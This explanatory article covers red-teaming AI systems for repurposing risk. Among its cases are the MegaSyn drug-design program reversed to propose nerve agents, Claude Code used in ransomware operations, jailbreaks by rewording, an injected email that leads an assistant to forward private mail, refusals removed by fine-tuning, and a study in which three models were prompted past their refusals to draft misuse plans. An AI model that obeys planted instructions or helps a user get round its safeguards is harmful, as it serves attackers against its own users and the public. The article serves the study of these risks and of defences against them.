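# Red-teaming AI systems for repurposing: how developers test whether a general-purpose system could be turned to malicious ends

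## What repurposing risk is and how testing for it differs from security testing

In red-teaming for repurposing, people or AI models act as malicious users and try to turn an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a harmful end that its maker did not intend. The system is an ordinary product, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, a program that designs drugs or a drone that can follow a person. It need not have a fault, because the testers want to know what harm it allows when it works as it should. They want to find out early enough for the developer to change the design, restrict access or decide against release. The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) published for AI practitioners, likewise makes assessing diversion and misuse part of the research and innovation process.

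*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), defines misuse risk as the possibility that someone intentionally uses a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. It distinguishes this from accidental risk, where the intended use has harmful effects that nobody wanted, such as a self-driving car crash, and from structural risk, where the spread of AI damages society at large, for example by causing mass unemployment that leads to unrest.

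Misuse, broadly, is any deliberate harmful use of a system. Repurposing is misuse of a system that someone else built for legitimate ends. Criminals who write their own program to commit fraud are not repurposing it.

Concern about repurposing is older than AI. In the 1990s the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual-use" to convey that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Many products without software can be repurposed too. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Toyota's pick-up trucks, which the terrorist organisation ISIS once favoured. They argue that AI still deserves separate attention because it reduces the skill some attacks require and lets one attacker work at a larger scale. It might also create new ways to do harm, though they cite only one experiment for this.

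Even people who agree that misuse happens disagree about how much difference AI makes. When the SIPRI team polled a small group of international experts, nine of the 14 who answered for the digital domain called generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) game-changing. Only three of the 11 who answered for the physical domain did.

### The forms repurposing takes

In the simplest form of repurposing, a user gives an unmodified system a harmful task. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, reported such a case in August 2025. According to Boulanin and colleagues, criminals used Claude Code, a version of the model for programming work, to plan and carry out parts of ransomware operations. The tool chose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and wrote the threatening notes. Its ability to work through a long job with little supervision is useful to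 programmers, and also to an extortionist working alone.

A user can also reverse the system's objective. Some AI systems search through many candidates and keep those that score well. If the score penalises a dangerous property, a user who can edit the score can reward that property instead, and the system will search just as effectively for candidates that have it. The SIPRI paper cites an experiment of this kind, in which a drug-discovery program designed toxic molecules.

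Retraining changes the model itself. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which businesses routinely do to adapt a model to their own work. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same process to remove a model's refusals or increase its harmful abilities. Anyone can attempt it on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its "weights") are free to download, run and alter. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service on models whose weights they don't release.

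Repurposing risk also depends on the tools a model is connected to. A language model on its own produces text. With a command line, a web browser or laboratory software attached, it can act on that text and use the result to try again. A developer that tested only the model on its own knows little about what it can do with the tools a user might add.

The last form is combination with other systems, in which the AI may look harmless on its own. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but fighters have used its drones on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. Features that let a drone navigate by itself or track a person are as useful to a soldier as to a farmer or a photographer. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, has developed its own methods of detecting when someone has armed one.

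These forms overlap (the extortion case involved both a harmful task and a model with tools), but each calls for different testing. A team that only types requests into a chat window will learn nothing about what the model could do after retraining. Testers therefore start from a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the system, through what chain of tasks, with what help from the system and to what harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a 2025 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that harm to the public often requires many steps, and that a model may help with only a few of them. The others can require physical infrastructure, materials or a means of distribution.

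### Red-teaming and benchmarking

AI developers borrowed red-teaming from cybersecurity, where a "red team" mounts realistic attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses and learn what an adversary could do. In AI, the term has come to be used more broadly. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, a 2024 submission from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues found at least four different activities called red-teaming.

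One kind of testing is stress testing by the developer's own staff. Microsoft did this for the language model GPT-4 and for its own search engine, Bing. Twenty specialists explored freely at first, and more than 50 later joined weekly sprints. A second kind is stress testing by outsiders. OpenAI, which made GPT-4, hired 50 experts for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour. A third kind is the crowd event. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, some 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to try to make models misbehave in up to 21 set ways.

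Ee and colleagues consider the remaining activity, adversary simulation, the closest to what cybersecurity people mean by red-teaming. A skilled group takes on the role of a particular attacker and pursues that attacker's goal over an extended period. In their example, the US research organisation RAND asked each of 14 three-person teams to plan a biological attack based on one of four scenarios. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology then judged the plans.

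The internet-only teams let RAND test whether the language model contributed to the plans, not just whether people using one could write an alarming plan. The comparison measures marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what malicious people can already do with existing tools. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about this added risk. AI researchers, as Boulanin and colleagues describe them, tend to worry that models lower the knowledge barrier. Biosecurity specialists more often answer that an attacker's intent, skill and money matter too, and that past weapons programmes found biological weapons neither easy nor cheap to make. Testing only what a model knows cannot resolve this disagreement.

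Benchmarking is the main alternative to red-teaming. Domain experts write a large set of questions with known answers. The questions may range from undergraduate material to specialised topics that few people outside the field know. The model answers them, and a second AI system can mark the answers. Developers can compare the scores between models and track them over time, and the test is cheap enough to repeat on every new version.

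A benchmark is limited by its questions, though. It does not probe the depth of a model's knowledge, and it misleads if the questions and answers were in the model's training data. It also cannot follow up. A red team that gets half an answer can ask for the rest, change its approach or break the job into smaller pieces, as a real attacker would. But red-teaming takes time, and its results depend heavily on how inventive and motivated the testers are. A sensible approach, which NIST's draft guidance recommends, is to use cheap automated tests first to pick out models that plainly lack a dangerous ability, then spend expert time on those whose results are worrying or unclear.

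### Two questions that need two tests

Suppose testers ask a chatbot a hundred questions about making a virus more dangerous, and it declines to answer any of them. The testers have learned that it declines direct requests, but almost nothing about what it could tell someone who got past the refusals.

Testers distinguish capability tests from safeguard tests. A capability test measures what a system can do for a malicious user when its safeguards are absent or removed. Safeguards are measures that hinder misuse, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, access limits, and monitoring. A safeguard test measures whether a malicious user can get harmful help despite these safeguards.

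In a capability test, refusals hide the abilities that testers want to measure. If they can, testers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, then try to bring out its full ability with better prompts, added software and further training. This is called elicitation, and a weak attempt produces a falsely reassuring result. NIST advises evaluators to account for any gap between the resources they use and those a real attacker could use.

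In a safeguard test, the red team tries to reach a specific goal while the system's protections stay on. Often the real goal is too dangerous or unlawful to attempt, so the team works on a proxy task, a harmless or less harmful substitute. NIST's drafters want the proxy to be at least as easy as the real task. If a well-equipped team fails at such a task, that is some evidence that it would also fail at the real one, whereas failure at a harder task would show very little.

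Neither result alone is enough to decide whether to release a model. Weak safeguards may not matter much if the model has little harmful ability, but if it has a lot, the decision depends on whether the safeguards work and whether they will still be in place when someone attacks. The same model might be acceptable on the developer's own servers, where the developer controls the filters and monitoring, but unacceptable as a download. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, and it can grow after release as people discover and share ways around the protections. Safeguards are often brittle. According to NIST, a model that has learned to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it.

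### How the tests differ from security tests

Security testing, by contrast, checks whether an attacker can make an AI system leak data, malfunction, stop working or grant access that it should refuse. Ee and colleagues use "effect-on-model" for dangers that let someone compromise the AI system itself, and "effect-on-world" for abilities that help someone attack other people and systems. Security testing looks for the first kind, where the AI system is the attacker's target or a route to it, while repurposing testing looks for the second.

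| | Security test | Repurposing test |
|---|---|---|
| What is held fixed | The system's proper function, and the rules on who may see or do what | The harmful goal, and the skill, money, time and access of the imagined user |
| What the tester may change | Inputs, login details, routes into the network, documents that the system will read | The task, the prompts, the objective, the model's parameters, the tools and systems around it |
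| What counts as success | The system breaks a rule: it leaks, fails, stops or lets the tester in | The user gets closer to the harmful goal than would be possible without the system |
| What skills the team needs | Knowledge of software, networks and attacks on machine learning | Knowledge of the harm itself (biology, fraud, weapons), plus skill at elicitation |
| What remedy follows | Usually a repair, then a repeat of the test | A change of access, monitoring, design or release; sometimes a halt to development |

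Of the differences in the table, the one in remedies has the largest practical consequences. If one customer of an online service can read another's files, engineers can correct the permission check without taking anything away from honest users. A successful repurposing test may not reveal a fault that engineers can correct. A system uses the same ability to write a persuasive fraud letter as to write a persuasive sales letter, so a developer that removed it would also remove the legitimate use.

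The remaining option is for developers to make the harmful use harder while preserving the other uses. When designing a system, they can strip hazardous material from the training data, filter the output or, in the case of a drone, program it to stay out of protected areas. When deploying it, they can ask users for identification, limit the service to approved customers or certain places, cap the number of requests, watch for suspicious use and cut off users who break the rules.

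Each measure has drawbacks. Boulanin and colleagues report that output filters on chatbots commonly block harmless requests because they overreact to certain words, and that filters can also slow down answers. Some choices also rule out others. Once a model's weights are widely available, the developer has very little power to withdraw them, so testing after an open-weight release is too late for most remedies. Security engineers also face difficult recalls, but they can generally ship an update.

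The same people may run both kinds of test, and both are called "red-teaming". NIST's definition in AI 800-1 covers harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. So if a developer says only that it has red-teamed a product, readers can't tell which kind of test it ran. Ee and colleagues urged NIST to define and distinguish the types of red-teaming, and they seem right.

### Where the line runs

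AI 800-1 draws one useful distinction, between unauthorized access and unauthorized use. Unauthorized access means getting into a system or asset without having been granted any access, or obtaining the code or weights needed to re-create a model. Unauthorized use means that someone with legitimate access uses the system for a forbidden purpose, for instance by breaking the terms of service or "jailbreaking" the model (getting it to drop its restrictions). AI 800-1 suggests penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, to address unauthorized access. Its capability tests and safeguard tests address what users could do once they have access.

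*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, counts some misuse as an attack. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Attackers of predictive AI, which classifies and forecasts, may seek to disrupt the service, corrupt its results or extract private information. The catalogue adds a fourth aim for generative AI, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker deliberately gets around the system owner's technical restrictions. These include safety training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

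By that definition, an attack must get around a restriction, so the catalogue does not count a harmful request that the model simply fulfils. Vassilev and colleagues keep the scope narrow because methods of circumvention are much the same whatever the harm, which lets them classify the methods without listing every harm. But a developer that used the catalogue as its only checklist would learn whether its defences break, and not how an undefended ability could help a criminal.

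GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, an undated trade-press article, describes a broader category called "abuse attacks", in which an attacker repurposes a system's intended use for their own ends. The 2025 catalogue has no class of that name, although it still lists "abuse" among its keywords.

Four cases show how far these distinctions carry.

Suppose an AI assistant with access to someone's mailbox opens a stranger's message containing an instruction to forward private mail, and the assistant obeys. This is a security failure, because the attacker has no account or permission and the victim is the assistant's own user. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a privacy compromise by "indirect prompt injection", meaning that the attacker plants the instruction in material the model will read. Boulanin and colleagues include it among their examples of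 misuse, which is fair if misuse means any deliberate harm done through an AI system, but it calls for security testing. Patches may not be enough, because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that smuggles commands into a database through an ordinary input. A developer may have to limit what the assistant can read and send, and accept that some planted instructions will get through.

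**A paying customer has the assistant write fraud scripts.** The customer uses their own account to ask for a script in which a caller poses as a bank employee, and the assistant writes it. Under AI 800-1, this would be unauthorized use if the terms of service forbid fraud. The attack catalogue doesn't cover it, because the customer met no technical restriction. This is purely repurposing, and a penetration test would not reveal it. To judge how serious it is, testers would have to find out whether the scripts are better than those a swindler can already copy from the internet, or whether they let one swindler do the work of twenty. If so, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, which would also hinder some legitimate users, such as novelists and the bank's own fraud trainers, or watch for accounts that produce these scripts in bulk.

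**A user talks a model out of a refusal.** The model declines a harmful request, then complies when the user rephrases it or wraps it in a story. AI 800-1 treats this as unauthorized use, and the catalogue treats it as misuse enablement. It belongs partly to security testing, because an adversary has defeated a barrier, and the developer can respond much as it would to any broken barrier, by strengthening the refusal and testing again. But the harm falls on the outside world, and how much harm depends on the ability behind the barrier. A security tester can report that the refusal failed, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the answer was useful, since a model talked into discussing explosives may still get the chemistry wrong. Strengthening the refusal is also less final than a software patch, because the ability is still in the model and another rewording may bring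 it out.

**A thief steals a model and retrains it.** The theft is unauthorized access, and ordinary security measures defend against it, such as limiting who inside the company can reach the weights, requiring two people to approve any transfer, and watching for large movements of data. The retraining is repurposing. The catalogue lists the removal of refusals by further training as "fine-tuning circumvention", which requires control of the model's parameters. The thief now has that control, and the stolen copy lacks the filters and monitoring that ran on the developer's servers. A penetration test can estimate how hard the theft would be, but only a capability test on a retrained copy can show what a thief could do with the model, and so how much protection the weights need. If a developer plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to retrain the model without stealing it, so the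 main question is what a retrained copy could do. That is why OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful tasks before releasing it.

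## A drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules

Reversing a system's objective can take much less work than retraining it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. In 2021 it changed the score that guides its molecule-designing program, MegaSyn, and left the program to run overnight. By the next day MegaSyn had produced about 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made.

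MegaSyn is a specialised program that designs molecules, but its case is relevant to general-purpose systems because it took only a small change to repurpose it.

### A talk for an arms-control conference

The idea came from outside the company, at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that Switzerland started in 2014. The series brings together scientists, companies and officials to discuss how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) write on behalf of the organisers that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to rethink their work.

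Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, had agreed to speak in September 2021. On 27 August he e-mailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to ask for examples of misuse, and suggested designing compounds like VX. His slides for a US government seminar, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (2024), reproduce the message. VX came to mind because the company already had a US defence project on how the human body breaks down nerve agents and related pesticides. Even so, the company's scientists and their co-authors wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us" (quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

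### How the reversal worked

A generator such as MegaSyn works in a loop. It proposes molecules, and other models, trained on measurements of existing compounds, predict how each one would behave in the body. A score combines the predictions. The program then bases its next proposals on the molecules that scored well, so over many rounds its proposals move towards whatever properties raise the score.

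MegaSyn normally rewards molecules that are likely to act on the disease and penalises those that are likely to harm the patient. For the experiment, the company turned that penalty into a reward. Urbina told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that the edit took "a couple of copy-and-paste changes".

A small edit was enough because the company had already done the hard part, which was building an accurate toxicity predictor. The company needed it to keep dangerous compounds out of its drugs, but it is just as useful to someone looking for such compounds. The program's other aim needed little change either. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX. Such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease.

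The toxicity penalty was there to produce better medicines, not to prevent misuse, and it did nothing to stop a user who could edit the score. The experiment therefore tested the program's capability to propose toxic molecules.

### What the program produced

The run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. About 40,000 molecules scored within the team's chosen threshold. When Urbina and Ekins looked up some of the top scorers in public databases, they found VX and other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest appeared to be new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

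Finding VX confirmed that the reversed search worked, but less strongly than it might seem, because the team had asked for substances similar to VX. Scientific American reports that the team did not enter VX's exact structure. The list of 40,000 molecules would have been shorter if the team had set a stricter threshold.

The toxicity of the new molecules is only a prediction. Any search that keeps the highest scorers will also tend to keep molecules whose toxicity the predictor has overestimated, so the predictions at the top of the list may be the least reliable. The company can't say how many of the new compounds would really be poisonous. It also didn't find out whether a chemist could make them, whether they would stay stable in storage, or whether anyone could deliver them to a target.

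Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made and tested none of the molecules, and chose to stop before checking whether the new ones were practical to synthesise, according to *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a statement it posted soon after publication. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the team was right to stop, and that it had an obligation to go no further once it could show a potential threat.

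### The dispute over synthesis

Some weapons specialists thought the experiment left out the part that matters, which is making a weapon in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies weapons of mass destruction, pointed out that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. Even scientists who tried to make known agents slightly more harmful often failed. She compared the output to a list of ingredients for a very elaborate cake that only a top chef with a full kitchen could bake, and told Radiolab that she found the article "a little bit too alarmist".

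*A different shade of grey*, a blog post by von Csefalvay (2022), written from within computational chemistry, argues that people in the field have long known that an algorithm that lowers toxicity can also raise it. No model reliably predicts whether a compound can be made at a sensible cost, and weapon designers need physical properties that have little to do with toxicity. He also doubts that anyone wants a new nerve agent, since VX is already lethal enough and existing antidotes would work as well against a new agent with the same mechanism.

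Brackmann and colleagues agree that known agents would be easier to make than new ones, although one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the article about the experiment. They add that a new chemical would not give an attacker a legal loophole, because any chemical used as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon under the treaty. Ekins's 2024 slides place all the compounds within the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

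The company replied that rediscovering VX and its close relatives was enough validation. It said that drug companies are under pressure to make and test the molecules their AI proposes, and that some may lack the ethical check that stopped this team. It also argued in its article that synthesis is less of a barrier than critics suppose, because many companies make chemicals to order and few checks would stop them from making a new toxic agent.

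The critics have the stronger argument about new nerve agents. An attacker with the skill to make one could more easily make a known one, so the list of proposed molecules might add little risk. But their objections don't address how easy it was to redirect the program, which the company had gone years without noticing. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, makes the same distinction and identifies the ease of redirection as the hazard, regardless of how toxic the particular molecules are. That goes slightly too far, because easy redirection is dangerous only if the output would help an attacker, and one success on a computer can't show how much it would help.

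The practical barriers may also be falling. According to another 2026 review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and hands-on skill still limit the risk, but general-purpose models are gradually overcoming these constraints. Unlike MegaSyn, a chatbot might be able to advise a user whose synthesis had failed, which is one reason developers now test language models on practical laboratory problems.

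### What the company withheld

In March 2022 Urbina, Ekins, Invernizzi and Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, leaving out many details. According to later slides by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Spiez reviewed and approved the text before the authors submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months. The journal then released the article by accident, and the authors learned of it from press coverage.

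Urbina encrypted the list of molecules and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. Other scientists wrote to ask for it, as did White House officials after the company briefed them in March 2022. Ekins refused them all. He told Radiolab that chemists who had the list would try to work out which molecules were easiest to make, and that he did not want to be responsible for the result.

Because the list of 40,000 molecules was kept secret, outside chemists could not check how many were plausible, as critics doubted they were, and officials could not use it to prepare defences. Secrecy protected the list better than the idea behind it, which an experienced programmer in the field could have worked out unaided. Ekins seems to have become less sure that publishing was right. In later slides, he asks whether it should have happened at all, and advises researchers to weigh benefits against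 risks before starting such work and to plan in advance how they will share the results. He and Urbina had given themselves about two weeks for this.

### What it recommended, and what it later sold

To raise awareness, the authors recommended discussion at scientific conferences, statements of wider impact in grant applications, and more ethical training, especially for computing students. They also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who designs toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. Hendrix notes in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that they called for an industry code of conduct under which companies would train employees and secure their technology.

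The recommendation that best fits the experiment is to offer such programs only through an application programming interface (API). Customers would send requests to software that stays on the developer's servers, so they would never obtain the score. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could be built to return only molecules with low predicted toxicity, and that the developer could limit who used it and how many molecules they could generate at once. A waiting list would give the developer time to check applicants' credentials.

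But an API can protect only the programs behind it. MegaSyn resembles open-source software that anyone can download, and von Csefalvay expects that a determined state would ignore controlled interfaces while honest researchers were inconvenienced by them. He is probably right about states, but an API could well stop a careless customer or a lone employee with a grudge.

In their article, the authors promised that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would restrict any models it offered to outsiders or provide them through an API. At that point the company had not licensed MegaSyn to anyone. Its practice has since changed, though not clearly toward tighter control. By July 2024, Ekins was saying that the company licensed its tools for generating molecules, and an undated page on the company's website offers MegaSyn either as a paid service or by annual licence on the client's own server. With the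 paid service, the company's staff run the program and see every request. Once a copy is on a client's server, protection against misuse depends on the company's choice of clients and on any limits built into the copy.

### Language models that look for misuse

A person had to notice that MegaSyn's score could be reversed. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could come up with this kind of idea by reading published research and proposing harmful uses for it.

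The researchers picked 51 recent papers on language technology that seemed open to misuse, covering five areas, including text generation and fairness. They then had to get past the refusals of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-pro. For each paper, each model identified datasets, methods or tools that a malicious user could exploit, posed a harmful research question and wrote a step-by-step proposal, which gave 153 proposals in all.

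One of the papers presented a tool for measuring bias in language models. GPT-4.1 turned it into a proposal for finding biases that such tools miss and exploiting them for covert manipulation. This resembles the MegaSyn case, because a good measure of a defect also helps people who are looking for that defect.

The three models also rated the proposals, including their own, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility of misuse and technical soundness. The overall score is the average of these three ratings, and a higher score means a more worrying proposal.

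| Model doing the marking | Mean score for GPT-4.1's proposals | Mean score for Grok-3's proposals | Mean score for Gemini-2.5-pro's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

The scores depend much more on which model scored the proposal than on which model wrote it. GPT-4.1 gave the highest scores for quality and Gemini-2.5-pro the lowest, although their scores for harmfulness largely agreed. In one case GPT-4.1 recorded that a proposal named its dataset when it did not, an error the other two models avoided. It also gave at least half of its own proposals exactly 4.33, its lowest score for any of them, so its scores barely separate a strong plan from a weak one. GPT-4.1 rated Gemini-2.5-pro's proposals higher than its own, so general leniency seems a better explanation for its high scores than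 the bias towards its own work that Hashemi and colleagues suspect.

The study shows that refusals failed in three leading models from 2025, which then produced organised, plausible-looking plans. It is much weaker evidence that the plans would work, because the models only simulated the experiments and no human specialist assessed the results. The researchers chose papers with obvious potential for misuse, so the study can't show how common such potential is in research generally. They also had no comparison group working without a model, so they did not measure marginal risk. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that human judges remain essential.

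## A three-stage way to assess misuse, and what OpenAI's early predictions missed

Hashemi and colleagues left open whether the models' plans would work and whether a criminal would bother with them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) treats these as separate questions. It is named for its three stages, in which researchers ask whether an AI system can do a harmful task at all (plausibility), then how well it does the task (performance), and then whether anyone uses it that way in practice (observed use).

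Suppose a company is developing a writing assistant that drafts and translates social media posts, and it wants to know whether propagandists would misuse it.

### Choosing which harmful uses to examine

Before the three stages begin, testers have to choose which harmful uses to assess, because a general-purpose system has an almost endless number of them. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking specialists, studying how people misused earlier technology, going through published lists of risks and noting what worries policymakers. Testers can also look for where a high-risk system seems most vulnerable.

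For the writing assistant, "propaganda" is too broad a category to test. It could mean long fake news articles, letters to politicians, or hundreds of short comments that seem to come from ordinary residents of a town. Each requires different skills from the model, and a safeguard against one may not work against another. Suppose the company chooses to test for the short comments.

That choice limits what the later stages can cover. Goldstein and Sastry imagine an AI system that breaks into air traffic control radio with a synthetic voice and causes crashes. No one will test whether pilots would be fooled unless someone first thinks of this misuse.

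### Can the system do it at all?

At the plausibility stage, testers need only one success. They work out which skills the task needs, decide what would count as success, and then try it. The comments would need idiomatic language, some knowledge of local politics and enough variety to look like the work of different people. The testers might count the attempt as a success if a local reader believed a batch of ten was real. They can also use a proxy task, such as writing ten comments in support of an imaginary library. By the same reasoning, a program like MegaSyn that can design harmless molecules can plausibly design harmful ones.

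Red-teaming is the usual method. AI models can do part of it, since they produce test prompts easily and judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Plausibility tests are quicker than experiments, and developers can run them before release. But almost any current language model could write those ten comments, so the company learns very little from a success about how worried it should be.

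A failure is harder to interpret. If the comments come out stiff and repetitive, the model may be incapable of better, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They cite a paper that found models did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". After release, the public will try far more of these tricks than a small red team can, and may discover an ability that the team missed.

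Retraining makes a failure more informative. If the model still writes poor comments after testers have trained it on good ones, it is unlikely to write good ones by default. Even this result isn't conclusive, and retraining leaves the testers with a more dangerous model that they must keep from leaking.

Goldstein and Sastry propose a safety margin, an idea borrowed from the engineering of safety-critical systems. Testers estimate how much fine-tuning and other later improvements usually add to a model's performance. If the model falls short of a harmful ability by less than that amount, they treat the harmful use as plausible. Suppose the company would worry if readers accepted 60 per cent of the comments as genuine, and its testers reach 50 per cent. If fine-tuning typically adds 15 points, the testers treat the assistant as capable.

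The margin helps only if past gains are a good guide to future ones. With a large enough margin, every harmful use becomes plausible, and the company again can't tell which ones to focus on. There is also no standard for the threshold, so it remains a matter of judgement.

### Who should do the testing

Goldstein and Sastry compare three ways to organise a red team. A company can use its own employees, who know the system best and often have the most practice at elicitation. But they may know too little about propaganda or pathogens, and they tend to share assumptions. If they believe the company wants to ship the product, they also have a reason to play down what they find or avoid investigating unfamiliar harms.

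Hired outsiders bring wider expertise and are less attached to the company's way of thinking. They can raise the alarm about a premature release if their contracts allow it. Outside testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements to protect company secrets, and Goldstein and Sastry want research into whether these agreements deter testers from speaking publicly about dangerous results. A company might also design the exercise mainly to placate regulators.

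An independent overseer, such as a government AI institute or an industry body, could arrange the outsiders' access instead. It could vet a tester once for several companies, set the rules on confidentiality and make findings public when necessary. Goldstein and Sastry compare such an overseer to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. The overseer would need money and strong security, and it might have to borrow elicitation tools from the companies it oversees.

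They suggest that government run a small number of mandatory tests and companies handle a wider range of lower risks, which seems sensible. Employees and a few hired native speakers would probably be enough to test the writing assistant. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon is a better candidate for government testing, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a company's mistake.

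### How well does it do it?

Performance tests check whether a propagandist would gain anything by using the assistant. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for disinformation, the model was more consistent with extreme headlines than with neutral ones. It did less well at writing a whole article in a particular newspaper's style without human help, so testing only headlines would have overstated its ability.

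Benchmarks are the cheapest performance tests, but a score for language quality can't show how readers will react. Experiments can test that directly. Goldstein and Sastry describe one by Spitale and colleagues, in which people were worse at recognising disinformation in tweets by GPT-3 than in tweets by humans. In another, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by AI and some by people. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. Someone who wanted to fake public opinion could therefore use AI letters to get legislators' attention, although a reply doesn't show that a legislator would vote differently.

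Neither experiment shows that using a language model would be worthwhile for a propagandist, which depends partly on cost. Musser, whose 2023 analysis Goldstein and Sastry also cite, modelled how the savings for an influence operation vary with the share of usable drafts and the chance of discovery. Suppose a propagandist needs ten minutes to write a comment and two minutes to check one from the model. If half of the drafts are usable, each usable comment takes four minutes. If only one in five is usable, each takes ten minutes, and the model saves no time. In general, the model saves time only if the checking time divided by the usable share is less than the writing time. Any accounts that the company bans add to the cost.

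Reaching an audience may also be harder than writing the material. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI lets propagandists produce more and translate better, but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. So the assistant could pass the plausibility stage easily and still be of little use to a malicious actor who has no audience.

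Public debate often skips this step. In an exercise reported in June 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result drew attention from policymakers and the press. The exercise did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it could not show marginal risk. Goldstein and Sastry say that later studies, which did make such comparisons, produced less clear-cut results.

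Performance tests have their own limits. Researchers can't ethically give a new model to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, to see how the agency would use it. Malicious users may also have a version of the model without the safeguards it had in the test. And the companies best at elicitation are under commercial pressure not to test their own products too thoroughly.

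### Does anyone do it in practice?

At the last stage, researchers look at what people do with the system after release. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the exact application, the kind of actor and the frequency. The writing assistant's makers may expect foreign governments to use it for comments but find a marketing firm using it to draft sales plans for a propaganda service, which would call for different safeguards.

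Predictions about adversaries are often wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to avoid detection.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor prompts and answers, though this reduces its users' privacy. It loses this ability once people can download the model, and investigators then have to rely on public traces, leaked chats and interviews. Reporters can also find details that technical data would miss. CNN's Clarissa Ward found that paid disinformation workers in Ghana used phones instead of laptops and shared a rent-free apartment. Databases of incidents let researchers compare many cases.

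Observed use is direct evidence, so researchers don't have to guess what malicious people would do. But it is available only after release, and it covers only the people someone has noticed. If careful propagandists behave differently from careless ones, collecting more careless cases could make the bias worse. An absence of misuse today is also weak evidence about next year's model. Goldstein and Sastry accept that the real process is less orderly than their three stages, since testers often go back and test something they had not thought of after misuse is discovered in a released model.

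### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI went through this process with its early language models. When it unveiled GPT-2 in 2019, it said the model was too dangerous to release lightly because people could use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI then released it fairly quickly anyway, according to The Decoder, an online magazine about AI.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered the model only through an API, at first to a small group. It reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much text they could generate. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared its rules and detection systems for risks identified by its own research and outside experts, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes code. Over the next two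 years, it stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

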